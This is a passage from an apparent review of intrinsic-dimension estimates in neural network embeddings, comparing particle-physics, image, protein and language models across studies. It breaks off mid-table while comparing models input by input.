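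When two particles collide and produce n others, n + 2 particles are involved. Each has three free components of momentum, because its known mass then fixes its energy. Conservation of energy and momentum removes four numbers. The amplitude also doesn't depend on the observer's orientation or velocity, which removes three rotations and three changes of velocity. The number of free variables is therefore

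$$3(n+2) - 4 - 6 = 3n - 4.$$

The main networks received only quantities that are the same for every observer, calculated from pairs of particles. A collision that produces a top quark, a top antiquark and a Higgs boson has ten such pairs but only five free variables. Bahl and colleagues applied TwoNN to the last hidden layer, using at least 10,000 collisions.

| Particles produced | Example | Free variables | TwoNN estimate |
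|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | W and Z bosons | 2 | Very close |
| 3 | Top quark, top antiquark and Higgs boson | 5 | Very close |
| 4 | Z boson and three gluons | 8 | Noticeable but small error |
| 5 | Z boson and four gluons | 11 | Noticeable but small error |

About 10,000 parameters and 10,000 training examples were enough for the estimates to settle near the expected values, and some processes needed fewer. With more than 100,000 training examples, the estimates for some processes were slightly too high, which Bahl and colleagues could not explain. Because these networks receive only 3n − 4 independent variables and cannot add any, the excess must be an estimator error, perhaps caused by uneven density.

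The agreement is informative because the network did not have to preserve all these variables. It predicts a single number, so its last hidden layer could have had one dimension. The estimates suggest that it kept every variable the amplitude depends on.

Bahl and colleagues also trained networks on the raw energies and momenta, without building in any symmetry. If the incoming particles travel along a fixed line, as in a collider, these inputs have two more dimensions than the amplitude needs. One comes from rotating the whole collision about that line, and the other from changing the observer's speed along it. The estimates still matched 3n − 4, so training had removed the two unnecessary directions or made them too small for TwoNN to detect.

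Unconstrained networks can therefore learn embeddings with the same estimated dimension as invariant ones. The amplitude networks had an easier task than many interatomic potentials, because they predict only a quantity that is the same for every observer, not forces, which have a direction. If that explains why the amplitude networks lose the unnecessary directions in their embeddings, the conservative Orb models should have embeddings of lower dimension than the direct ones when the structures are randomly rotated.

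## Comparisons of image models

Nobody can check an image model's estimated dimension against a known answer, because ordinary photographs have no known number of free variables, unlike particle collisions, which have 3n − 4. But hundreds of image models are public and can process the same photographs, so they are the easiest kind of model to compare.

### Fourteen convolutional networks

In an early systematic comparison, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) studied 14 networks that classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes: AlexNet, eight VGGs and five ResNets. At successive layers, they applied TwoNN to 500 images from each of the seven largest classes and averaged the seven estimates. In the VGGs and ResNets, the average peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell to low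 values near the output. Their curves nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth, although these networks had between 11 and 152 layers. The average rose less in AlexNet.

As Schulte and Rügamer later argued, such a rise can't mean that the layers add dimensions. An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues suggests another explanation. They brightened each MNIST digit image uniformly by a random amount. This gave the images an extra way to vary, yet the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to 3, because differences in brightness now dominated the distances between images. A small network trained on these images still classified 98% of them correctly, and the estimate rose in its early layers, which it had not done for the original digits. The early layers had presumably shrunk the brightness direction enough for the other directions to affect the estimate.

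Training produces the rise and fall in intrinsic dimension across layers. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the TwoNN estimate stayed nearly flat from layer to layer. When Ansuini and colleagues trained the digit network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate grew in the later layers instead of falling.

They then looked more closely at the last hidden layer, using about 2,000 training images from all 1,000 classes. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates more often had the right label among their top five guesses. The correlation between dimension and this accuracy had a magnitude of 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. The dimension therefore did not converge to one value even among networks with the same task and training images, and most of its variation was associated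 with accuracy.

Too few images alone would not explain the low estimates. For VGG-16's last hidden layer, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, whereas capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and the same covariance as the embeddings. The estimate for this cloud was about a hundred times higher, so the embeddings must have structure that the covariance does not capture.

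That structure could be clustering by class instead of a smooth low-dimensional surface. A sample of 2,000 images from 1,000 classes contains about two per class. An accurate network tends to put those two close together and the other images farther away, which lowers the estimate just as near-copies do. For example, 20-dimensional data have an average log ratio of 0.05. If one image in five had a second neighbour 1.5 times as far away as its classmate, the average would rise to about 0.12 and the maximum-likelihood estimate would fall to about 8. This effect could account for some of the correlation with accuracy. Repeating the measurement on many images of a single class would remove the effect.

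Ansuini and colleagues also give a reason to expect an intrinsic dimension near 10 at the output. Ten binary coordinates can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 classes, just enough for ImageNet's 1,000. If ten dimensions were required, networks would have similar output dimensions because they share a list of labels, whatever they had learned about images. But two continuous coordinates are enough in principle, since a network could place the classes around a circle and assign each image to the nearest one, although small errors would then change the answer.

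### One estimate per class

*Universality of Intrinsic Dimension of Latent Representations Across Models* (Scheidt and Hansen, 2023) compared the intrinsic dimensions of individual CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes in three image transformers. The dimension differed between classes, but each class's dimension agreed between networks, even across different pretraining methods, fine-tuning and model sizes.

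Comparing estimates class by class is more demanding than comparing one number for a whole dataset, because the networks' estimates have to agree for every class. The strength of the evidence depends on how small the differences between networks are relative to the differences between classes. Agreement to within one unit would be strong evidence of convergence if the classes ranged from 10 to 20, but if they differed by only a unit or two, estimates from three networks could agree that closely without the networks having much in common. CIFAR-100 has 600 images per class, so random error alone is about 4% of each estimate.

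The images could explain the pattern. Brown and colleagues found that classes differ in dimension even in raw pixels, so a class whose images vary little may have a low dimension in any network that preserves most of its input. Estimating the dimensions of the same classes from pixels would test this. It is also unclear why fine-tuning did not disrupt the agreement here, given that Yang and colleagues found that it lowered the dimension in protein models.

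### Raw pixels as a baseline

The camera experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the expected dimension is 6, includes a pixel baseline.

| Representation | What the model learned to do | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | nothing | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| DUSt3R | reconstruct 3D scenes | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| CroCo | complete one view of a scene from another | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| VGGT | reconstruct 3D scenes | 7.7 | 5.4 |
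| DINOv2 | match altered copies of unlabelled images | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| V-JEPA | predict hidden parts of videos | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| DINOv3 | match altered copies of unlabelled images | 10.8 | 7.9 |

The TwoNN estimate for the pixels is closer to 6 than the estimate for any model, so a value in this range doesn't require any learning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the measure is too easily met to distinguish the models. The choice of estimator also affects the result about as much as the choice of model. The two estimates for V-JEPA differ by 4.4, while the maximum-likelihood estimates for all six models differ by at most 3.5.

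TwoNN gives the higher value in every row, possibly in part because the images are video frames. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed points at equal intervals along a helix, which is one-dimensional, and the TwoNN estimate went to infinity as they added points. Each point has a neighbour on either side at almost the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1, which makes the estimate high. When a camera moves steadily, the frames before and after a given frame are also at similar distances from it. If those distances typically differed by 10%, TwoNN would give about 10 for a single path through the room. The effect on the values in the table depends on how densely the frames cover each path and how often the camera returns to the same place.

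### Sixty ConvNeXt models and eight brains

Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. Their main analysis uses 60 versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows several features from transformers, ranging in size from "atto" to "xxlarge". Of these, 36 were trained on labelled ImageNet collections of three sizes, and the other 24 were first trained to match images with captions from the web. Many are close relatives, such as one pretrained network fine-tuned at two image resolutions, so they provide much less than 60 independent pieces of evidence.

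The evaluation images come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which also contains brain scans of eight people looking at the same pictures. The scans use functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. To measure a model's alignment with the brain, Yu and colleagues did the following:

1. They reduced the model's embeddings to their first 300 principal components.
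2. They fitted a linear map from those components to the response of each voxel.
3. They measured how much of the response the map explained for images left out of the fitting.

The researchers focused on the extrastriate body area, a region that responds strongly to pictures of bodies. The median model there reached roughly 60% of the highest score possible given the noise in the scans. To measure alignment between two models, they predicted each model's components from the other's in the same way and averaged the results of both directions. They then scored each model by its alignment with the model that had the highest ImageNet accuracy.

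Using the Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 100, they found that models with lower dimension had higher accuracy, closer alignment with the best model and closer alignment with the brain. The link with the brain held in every visual region they examined and in all eight people. (One supplementary passage calls this correlation positive, which contradicts the main text and is probably a slip.)

Model size could explain much of the correlation between dimension and accuracy. The logarithm of the number of parameters had a correlation of −0.756 with dimension and 0.949 with accuracy. If size affected both and nothing else connected them, dimension and accuracy would still have a correlation of about −0.756 × 0.949 = −0.72. A strong correlation therefore doesn't show that low dimension helps a model classify images. Comparing models of the same size would test this better.

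Dimension also fell as the pretraining dataset grew. This is the study's most important result for convergence because it means that dimension depends on scale even within one architecture. The estimates fall from roughly 20 for small models to roughly 12 for large ones. They might level off at some size, but the study does not establish this, and a correlation coefficient can't show whether the fall is steady or slowing.

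### Four families

Yu and colleagues then compared 20 of the ConvNeXts with 20 ResNets, eight ResMLPs (which use linear layers instead of convolutions) and three vision transformers (ViTs). Average dimension did not differ systematically between the four families, even though models aligned much more closely within a family than across families. The correlations of dimension with accuracy and alignment became weaker but remained statistically significant.

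This is the best evidence from image models that architecture has little effect on dimension. But the comparison could have missed a difference between the averages, especially with only three transformers. All three were pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the transformer architecture from the effect of that task. The averages also depend on which model sizes were sampled from each family, since dimension depends on size. A better comparison would match models by size and training data and report how large a difference between families the data can rule out.

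Yu and colleagues also chose the best neighbourhood size, k, for each analysis from their earlier ConvNeXt results. This was 50 for accuracy and for alignment between models, but 1,000 for alignment with the brain. Choosing k this way tends to exaggerate correlations, particularly because the 20 ConvNeXts in the comparison presumably helped determine the choice. A neighbourhood size of 1,000 also fits poorly with their conclusion that local dimension is what matters.

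### Why the correlations weaken at large k

In the ConvNeXt analysis, the correlations were strongest for small neighbourhoods, weakened as k grew, and changed sign with some estimators. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with two estimators besides Levina–Bickel. Plain averaging can't be the cause, because at a given k it inflates every model's estimate by the same factor, which leaves correlations unchanged.

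A more likely cause is that large neighbourhoods extend beyond a single cluster of similar images. Suppose two models both arrange images in clusters of 50. The dimension inside the clusters is 10 for one model and 15 for the other, and both arrange the clusters in a 12-dimensional pattern. With k = 20, the estimates are about 10 and 15. With k = 1,000, all but 49 of the neighbours are in other clusters. If the 1,000th neighbour is three times as far away as the edge of the cluster, the estimates are about 7.2 and 7.3, nearly equal even though the models still differ inside their clusters.

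Two further tests by Yu and colleagues fit this explanation. In the first, they chose a random image for each model, took its 1,000 nearest neighbours and estimated the dimension of that set alone. The correlations stayed significant across a range of k. In the second, they took 1,000 images at random from the whole dataset, and the correlations weakened and varied with k. The two sets are the same size, but the random images are much farther apart, so the relevant scale is distance rather than k. The first test used only one neighbourhood per model, and averaging over many would make it more convincing.

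### The link with accuracy in other models

Mordacq and colleagues found a similar link between dimension and accuracy in 33 models, including ResNets and transformers, most of them trained without labels. Their estimator uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. For n points on a d-dimensional manifold, the tree's length grows like n^((d−1)/d). They compute the length for samples of increasing size and plot its logarithm against log n. If the slope is m, the dimension is 1/(1 − m), so a slope of 0.9 gives 10 and a slope of 0.95 gives 20. This method also estimates the dimension of the evenly spaced helix correctly.

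Each model's accuracy was measured by training a linear classifier on its embeddings. Models with lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 between dimension and accuracy on each of four image datasets. Intrinsic dimension on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other datasets. CLIP and similar models, which learn by matching images with captions, departed most from the trend.

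The link between intrinsic dimension and accuracy was less reliable among versions of one model. Mordacq and colleagues used VICReg, a method for learning from unlabelled images, to train versions with different learning rates. Their accuracies ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%, and the version with the lowest dimension reached only 62.3%.

### Brain predictions improve with linear dimension

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found what looks like the opposite result in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*. They measured "effective dimensionality" (the participation ratio) in 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, mostly ResNets. Some networks were trained to classify objects, some were trained without labels, and some had random weights. Before computing the ratio, they averaged each feature over all positions in the image, so that the ratio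 would reflect the variety of features and not where they occur.

They then used each layer to predict activity at 168 recording sites in a high-level visual area of two monkeys as the monkeys viewed 3,200 images. Layers with higher linear dimension better predicted responses to images left out of the fitting. This also held among layers at the same depth, and separately among networks trained with labels, networks trained without labels and untrained networks. They found a similar pattern in human brain scans, but not in monkey V1, an early visual area.

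The prediction method could explain part of this. A linear map can give irrelevant directions zero weight, so a model with many directions is more likely to contain the relevant ones. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that high-dimensional models should therefore predict better with this method even if the brain's representation is low-dimensional.

They also found that layers with higher linear dimension were better at classifying images from new categories, an advantage that doesn't involve the brain. They took 50 object categories that the networks had not trained on, averaged the embeddings of 50 images from each, and assigned new images to the category with the nearest average. The suggested reason is geometric. If a category's embeddings spread equally in d directions, only about 1/√d of a typical embedding's distance from the average lies along any one line, such as the line towards another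 category. That is 32% for d = 10 and 10% for d = 100, so categories overlap less in high dimensions.

### Can local and linear measures both be right?

The two results are compatible, because a representation can have a low local dimension and a high linear one. The ten separate flat sheets, for example, have a local dimension of 2 and a linear dimension of about 9. A good image model might similarly place different kinds of object in many different directions while keeping variation small around each image. This might also explain the change of sign at large k. If better models arrange their clusters in more directions, their dimension estimates could be lower within clusters but higher across them.

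Mordacq and colleagues found some evidence of this in real models. They trained many versions of three models with different settings, then tried two ways of choosing the best version without labels. One picks the version with the lowest intrinsic dimension. The other, an existing method called RankMe, picks the version with the highest effective rank, a linear measure based on how evenly the embeddings spread across directions. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

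| Model | Range over all versions | Lowest intrinsic dimension | Highest effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5–69.1% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| DINO | 48.4–69.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0–66.5% | 66.4% | 61.9% |

Both methods always chose a version in the upper half of the range, even though one selects for low dimension and the other for high dimension. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the two measures may indicate curvature. Separate clusters could also produce such a gap, as the ten sheets do.

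The brain results remain harder to reconcile because the two studies used different networks, layers and recordings. Yu and colleagues compared the embeddings of whole models, while Elmoznino and Bonner compared convolutional layers at all depths. Computing both measures on the same layers and using those layers to predict the same brain data would settle whether each measure helps independently of the other.

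Elmoznino and Bonner also warn against comparing linear dimension across very different architectures, because features such as normalisation layers can change the variance of each direction without changing what the network has learned. They use this to explain why Conwell and colleagues, who studied a more varied set of networks, found no link between linear dimension and how well a network predicts brain activity. The warning partly applies to nearest-neighbour estimates too, since rescaling some coordinates can change which points are neighbours. Architectures could therefore have similar average estimates because real differences between them happen to cancel out.

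### Matching captions or reconstructing pixels

Most of the models above learned to recognise what is in an image, or something close to it. *Twins*, which aims to combine two kinds of image representation, compares models with very different goals. SigLIP learned to match images with their captions, while the FLUX.2 autoencoder learned to compress and reconstruct images. Using TwoNN on images of a single class, *Twins* reports a dimension of about 15 for SigLIP and 35 for the autoencoder, although SigLIP's vectors have 768 coordinates and the autoencoder's only 128.

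A caption seldom mentions the exact texture of a dog's fur, so SigLIP can discard or shrink that variation, whereas the autoencoder has to keep it to reproduce the picture. The true gap in intrinsic dimension may be larger than 20, because nearest-neighbour estimators usually underestimate high dimensions more than low ones.

SigLIP's estimate for images of all classes together was only about 8.5, lower than for a single class, even though mixing classes can't lower the true dimension below that of a typical class. *Twins* attributes the low value to SigLIP packing each class into a dense cluster far from the others, which distorts the estimate. The distortion lowers the estimate by more than 40% here, and the same kind of distortion could affect the last-layer estimates by Ansuini and colleagues.

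SigLIP and the autoencoder also differ in architecture and training data, so the training goal may not explain the whole gap in estimated dimension. Training one architecture on the same photographs, once to match captions and once to reconstruct pixels, would isolate the effect of the goal. Whatever the cause, two widely used image models can differ by more than a factor of two in estimated dimension on the same kind of image, which limits any claim of convergence.

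## Comparisons of language and protein-sequence models

For a transformer that reads sequences, the estimated dimension depends partly on how researchers reduce the token vectors in each layer to one vector per text.

### Which vector represents a text

Most studies of language models use the last token's vector. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023) points out that this vector carries information from the whole text and that the model uses it to predict the next token.

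Protein models such as ESM-2 fill in hidden amino acids from the context on both sides, so the last position has no special role. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all positions instead. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats all the tokens in one text as the set of points, which gives a dimension for each text rather than for a collection of texts.

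With the last-token method, intrinsic dimension should rise somewhat in the early layers. Before the first layer, the last token's vector encodes only the token itself and, in some models, its position, so texts that end in the same word can start with identical vectors. Attention then makes these vectors differ by adding information from earlier words. The non-increase theorem doesn't rule out this rise, even ignoring the argument that sets of text embeddings have dimension zero, because it applies to the vectors of all the tokens together, and the last token's vector can gain variation from the others.

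Averaging tends to lower the estimated intrinsic dimension. When Valeriani and colleagues compared whole layers of a convolutional network with averages over image positions, the drop was largest early in the network, but the estimates still rose and then fell across layers. The early layers had as few as 16 channels, so their averages could have at most 16 dimensions. This limit should matter much less for transformers, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, though they didn't test one.

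Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on which vector within a layer is measured. Each transformer block computes updates and adds them to a running vector, the residual stream. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of both in 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions. Across layers, the estimate for the updates rose and then fell sharply, while the estimate for the residual stream changed more smoothly, often in one direction. A study of one model could therefore find a clear peak or none, depending on which vector it used.

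### Protein models and image transformers

Valeriani and colleagues compared three sizes of ESM-2 with three sizes of Image GPT (iGPT), a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of pixels and predicts the next one. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN throughout.

| Model | Parameters | Coordinates | Peak estimate | Low point after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 480 | 20 | 5–7 |
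| ESM-2 | 650 million | 1,280 | 25 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 2,560 | 32 | 5–7 |
| iGPT small | 76 million | 512 | 25 | no second peak |
| iGPT medium | 455 million | 1,024 | 28 | 22 |
| iGPT large | 1.4 billion | 1,536 | 32 | 22 |

The estimated intrinsic dimension peaked in the first part of the network in all six models. In the protein models, it then fell and stayed low for more than half of the layers before rising again at the end, where the network has to recover individual amino acids. Four other protein models, with different designs and training sets, had the same three phases. In the medium and large iGPT models, a second, shallower peak followed the low point. The profile developed during training, since the large iGPT's curve was flat beforehand. In both the large iGPT and the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the early peak formed before the low region.

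The peak grew with model size in both families. The ESM-2 comparison used the same proteins and the same averaging for every model, and the peak was 60% higher in the largest model than in the smallest. The true gap may be larger, because TwoNN compresses high values. The iGPT comparison is less controlled. The small, medium and large models read images of 32 × 32, 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels, so the larger models received more detail, which alone could have raised the peak.

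Intrinsic dimension peaked at 32 in the largest models of both families, but this is probably a coincidence. The reported values come from a random quarter of each dataset, about 6,300 proteins and 22,500 photographs, so both the kind of data and the number of points differ.

The low values of 5 to 7 in the protein models are a better example of convergence, because they hardly changed while the number of parameters rose 86-fold. Valeriani and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of aligned protein sequences without a neural network gave values of 6 to 12.

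Evolutionary relationships may explain this agreement. In a second protein collection, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours in these layers were its distant relatives, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. The low estimate may therefore describe how proteins vary within groups of relatives, which all the models place close together. Distant relatives can have very different sequences, so the models must have learned to group them, but the estimate could still depend on which proteins are in the collection.

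### What happens at the peak in language models

Cheng and colleagues ran their shuffled-text experiment on similarly sized versions of OPT, Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, all with 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 coordinates. On normal text, the peak in intrinsic dimension ran from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, and from about layer 17 to 23 in OPT.

To find out what changes at the peak, they compared each text's neighbours in different layers. For each of N texts, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A and looked up that neighbour's rank in layer B. If rᵢ is the rank for text i, the "information imbalance" is

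$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

If the nearest neighbours are the same in both layers, every rank is 1 and Δ is close to 0. If the neighbours in one layer are unrelated to those in the other, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is close to 1. Around the peak, Δ from the current layer to the first layer was high, so texts that were close together at the peak were often far apart in the first layer.

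Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors to test what information the vectors contained:

- **Surface features.** Accuracy at judging a sentence's length fell through the peak. Accuracy at detecting particular words also fell, then partly recovered in later layers, probably because the model was preparing to output a word.
- **Grammar and meaning.** The classifiers had to detect swapped words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order. Accuracy generally reached its highest level, or close to it, during the peak.
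- **Practical tasks.** Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and comments as toxic or not, also levelled off during the peak.

In OPT, the peak came later, and accuracy on grammar and meaning also levelled off later. This suggests that the peak is linked to this processing and not just to a particular depth, but the evidence comes from only one model.

Baroni and colleagues tested the role of these layers more directly by removing one layer at a time and checking whether the model still predicted the same next word. In four of six models, removing a layer within the peak changed the predictions for nested sentences especially often. In Qwen, the most sensitive layers came just after the peak, and in Gemma the effect was stronger for sentences without nesting. The peak layers therefore seem to matter for complex sentences in most models. But removing a layer removes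 everything it does, so this doesn't show that the high dimension itself is useful.

These results seem to conflict with those of Valeriani and colleagues, who found the most abstract information at the low point after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and checked whether nearest neighbours had the same label, which works best when the label accounts for most of the distance between points. A trained classifier can find the label even when the label accounts for little of that distance. The information could therefore appear at the peak but account for most of the distance only later.

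An early test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fits this explanation. Valeriani and colleagues applied their method to film-review sentences and found that neighbouring sentences shared the same sentiment most often at the profile's first low point, as in the other models they tested. However, the profile had three peaks, which made it more complicated than those of the smaller language models.

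Cheng and colleagues found that models tended to predict the next word better when the peak in intrinsic dimension began earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between where the peak began and the model's average prediction error. The correlation between the peak's height and the error was −0.46 and not statistically significant. Both correlations used 15 data points, but these came from only five models tested on three text collections, so the evidence is weaker than the number of points suggests.

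### Repeated words and a second peak

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) showed that the variety of last words can change which of two sets of texts has the higher estimated intrinsic dimension. They applied GRIDE to 10,000 texts that ended in nouns and 10,000 that ended in prepositions. The estimate was higher for nouns at nearly every layer, but the noun set had over 2,600 different last words, while the preposition set had about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 texts per word, the estimate was higher for prepositions.

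The reversal happens because language models place occurrences of the same word close together, even in different contexts. Suppose each last word appears in m texts, and GRIDE compares the distances to neighbours k/2 and k. There are three cases:

- If k is less than m, both neighbours can be the same word, so the estimate describes how that word's vector varies with context.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must be different words, so the estimate describes how the words are arranged.
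- In between, the nearer neighbour can be the same word but the farther one cannot, so the estimate mixes the two.

With 10,000 texts and k = 128, the change begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 different words. Osman and colleagues found it at the predicted point in all eight models they tested, which had 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The change therefore depends on the dataset and the estimator, not on the model. Comparing models on the same texts at the same k largely avoids the problem, but comparing results from different studies does not.

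The middle peak appeared whether the neighbours were the same word or different ones, so repeated words don't explain it. Repeated words can, however, produce a second peak near the output. In late layers, repeats of a word are less tightly grouped, so more of the neighbours are other words. This caused a sharp late peak when the number of different words was close to the point where neighbours change from the same word to different ones. Osman and colleagues consider this late peak an artefact.

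Two other studies have found late peaks. Cheng and colleagues found one in all five of their models, usually smaller than the first peak. Baroni and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found a middle peak in all of them, but a late one only in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Both studies included the same versions of Llama and Mistral, so whether these models have a late peak seems to depend on the measurement. Cheng and colleagues used 20-word texts and larger neighbourhoods, while Baroni and colleagues used 100-word texts and TwoNN. Ordinary text has both very common and very rare last words, so repeated words could have contributed to the late peaks, but neither study tested this.

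### Six models with similar peaks

The strongest evidence for similar peak heights comes from *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026), which compares a small and a larger model from each of three families.

| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN peak | Levina–Bickel peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT (125 million) | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
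| Pythia (160 million) | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT (1.3 billion) | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia (1 billion) | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The TwoNN peaks range from 19.2 to 22.1, although the number of coordinates varies by a factor of 2.7. The highest peak is 15% above the lowest with TwoNN and 29% above it with the Levina–Bickel estimator, so how closely the peaks agree depends on the estimator.

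GPT-2 has the lowest peak and Pythia the highest at both sizes and with both estimators, and the larger model in each family always has the higher peak. Some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful, because the random error of a TwoNN estimate here is about 0.5, but the consistent order suggests that model family and size still have a small effect.

Mabrok used the vector of every token in passages from Wikipedia, about 1,800 vectors per layer. With so few points, the estimates are probably too low and too close together. If the points were spread evenly over a sphere, TwoNN estimates of 19 and 22 would correspond to true dimensions of about 24 and 29. Using every token also mixes the two situations that Osman and colleagues identified, because a common word such as "the" has many other occurrences nearby while a rare word has none. The estimates therefore can't be compared with last-token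 estimates for whole texts.

### Differences between individual texts

A single dimension estimate for a collection of texts can hide large differences between them. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, estimated a separate dimension around each text in Pythia, Qwen and Apertus. At one early, one middle and one late layer, they applied the angle-based estimator ESS to each text's 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference texts. The average dimension rose from the early to the middle layer in all three models and then fell or levelled off, but the estimates varied widely between texts within each layer.

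They then tried to predict each text's dimension from 46 features, such as its length and its share of nouns and pronouns. In the middle layer, these features explained 44% to 55% of the variation, more than in the early or late layers. In the same kind of test, how well the model predicted the text explained almost none of the variation. Dimension tended to be lower for texts with many common nouns and long words, which are typical of technical writing, and higher for texts with more pronouns and verbs, which are typical of stories and informal writing.

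A model's average dimension can therefore depend on the mix of texts. Similar features predicted the dimension in all three models, which suggests that texts with high dimensions in one model tend to have high dimensions in the others. Correlating the individual texts' dimensions between models would test this more directly.

Cheng and colleagues compared novels only with other novels, whereas Domenichelli and colleagues compared each text with a varied collection. A text's estimated dimension depends on the other texts in the sample as well as on the text itself, so the result for stories does not necessarily contradict the lower peaks that Cheng and colleagues found for novels. The estimates for stories are also not very local, because each uses 1,000 neighbours, which is one-fifteenth of the reference texts.

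### Similar shapes, different heights

The evidence for a similar shape is fairly strong. Intrinsic dimension peaks in the early or middle layers of protein models, image transformers and many families of language model. The peak appears with several estimators and in measurements that use the last token, an average of tokens, every token in a collection or the tokens of one text. However, OPT's peak is later, and many models differ near the output.

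Joshi and colleagues found that the profiles of their 28 models were highly correlated when they matched layers by relative depth. However, correlation compares the shapes of profiles, not their heights. If one model's estimates are 8, 20 and 12 and another's are 16, 40 and 24, the correlation is 1 even though the second profile is twice as high. Across their models, tasks and layers, the estimates mostly ranged from 5 to 37.

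Estimates of intrinsic dimension also changed with the prompt. When Joshi and colleagues added more worked examples, the estimate at the last layer generally fell. Unlike in image classifiers, a low estimate at that layer did not reliably indicate high accuracy. The correlation between the estimate and accuracy varied greatly between tasks and disappeared among models that did better than the baseline.

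Comparing heights between studies is difficult because their methods differ so much.

| Study | Vectors | Inputs | Points | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues, ESM-2 | Average over tokens | Proteins | About 6,300 | TwoNN |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token | 20-word texts | 10,000 | GRIDE |
| Baroni and colleagues | Last token | 100-word texts | 10,000 | TwoNN |
| Mabrok | Every token | Wikipedia passages | About 1,800 | TwoNN and Levina–Bickel |
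| Domenichelli and colleagues | Last token | Texts of up to 100 tokens | 15,000 reference texts | ESS |

Peak heights can therefore be compared fairly only within a study, and studies disagree about whether they are similar across models. Mabrok's six models had similar peaks, but the peaks of the three ESM-2 models ranged from 20 to 32. Cheng and colleagues provide the best test of different language-model families, because their models had the same number of coordinates and received the same texts. OPT and Pythia had higher peaks than the other three. Pythia's peak rose with model size, but it rose less between 6.9 and 12 billion parameters than between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The height might level off in larger models, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish this.

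## Whether equal dimension means shared structure

Similar dimensions in different models are a sign of shared structure only if nothing else would make the dimensions similar. Some researchers treat them as such a sign because models with different designs and training data could have had any dimension from one to several hundred. They reason that similar values would be a strange coincidence unless the models had found the same description of the data.

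### Equal dimensions without shared structure

A sphere and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) are both two-dimensional but differ in structure. The directions in which a telescope can point form a sphere, and the positions of a robot arm with two freely turning joints form a torus. TwoNN uses only small patches of the data, so with enough points it estimates a dimension of about 2 for both. But no continuous map matches the points of a sphere one-to-one with those of a torus, because every loop on a sphere can shrink to a point, while a loop through the hole of a torus cannot.

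Two models' embeddings can also have the same intrinsic dimension while encoding different properties of the data. Suppose a set of pictures shows a disc that varies in position along a line, brightness and hue. If one model encodes only position and brightness, and another encodes only brightness and hue, both sets of embeddings are two-dimensional but share only brightness.

Dimension estimators also ignore which input produced which vector. If we randomly reassign a model's embeddings to the inputs, any correspondence with another model disappears, but the distances between vectors stay the same, and so does every dimension estimate.

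For real models, the most important objection is that equal intrinsic dimensions may reflect only the photographs or molecules being embedded. Smooth encoders that preserve the inputs' dimension all produce embeddings of that dimension, whatever they have learned. Comparing trained models with untrained ones and with hand-built descriptions of the same inputs tests this objection better than surveying more trained models.

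If two models have different true dimensions, their embeddings can't be matched point for point without stretching or shrinking some distances by arbitrarily large factors. Equal true dimensions therefore still rule out some differences between models. For example, one model's embeddings can't encode everything the other's do plus several independent variables, such as the orientation of freely rotated molecules. Equal estimates rule out much less, because stretching an embedding along some directions can change its estimated dimension.

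### Comparing two models input by input

Unlike dimension estimators, alignment measures use information about which points in two models' embeddings come from the same input. For example, suppose three models each map four inputs, a, b, c and d, to a single coordinate. Model B squares model A's coordinates, and model C swaps model A's coordinates for b and d.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
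|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
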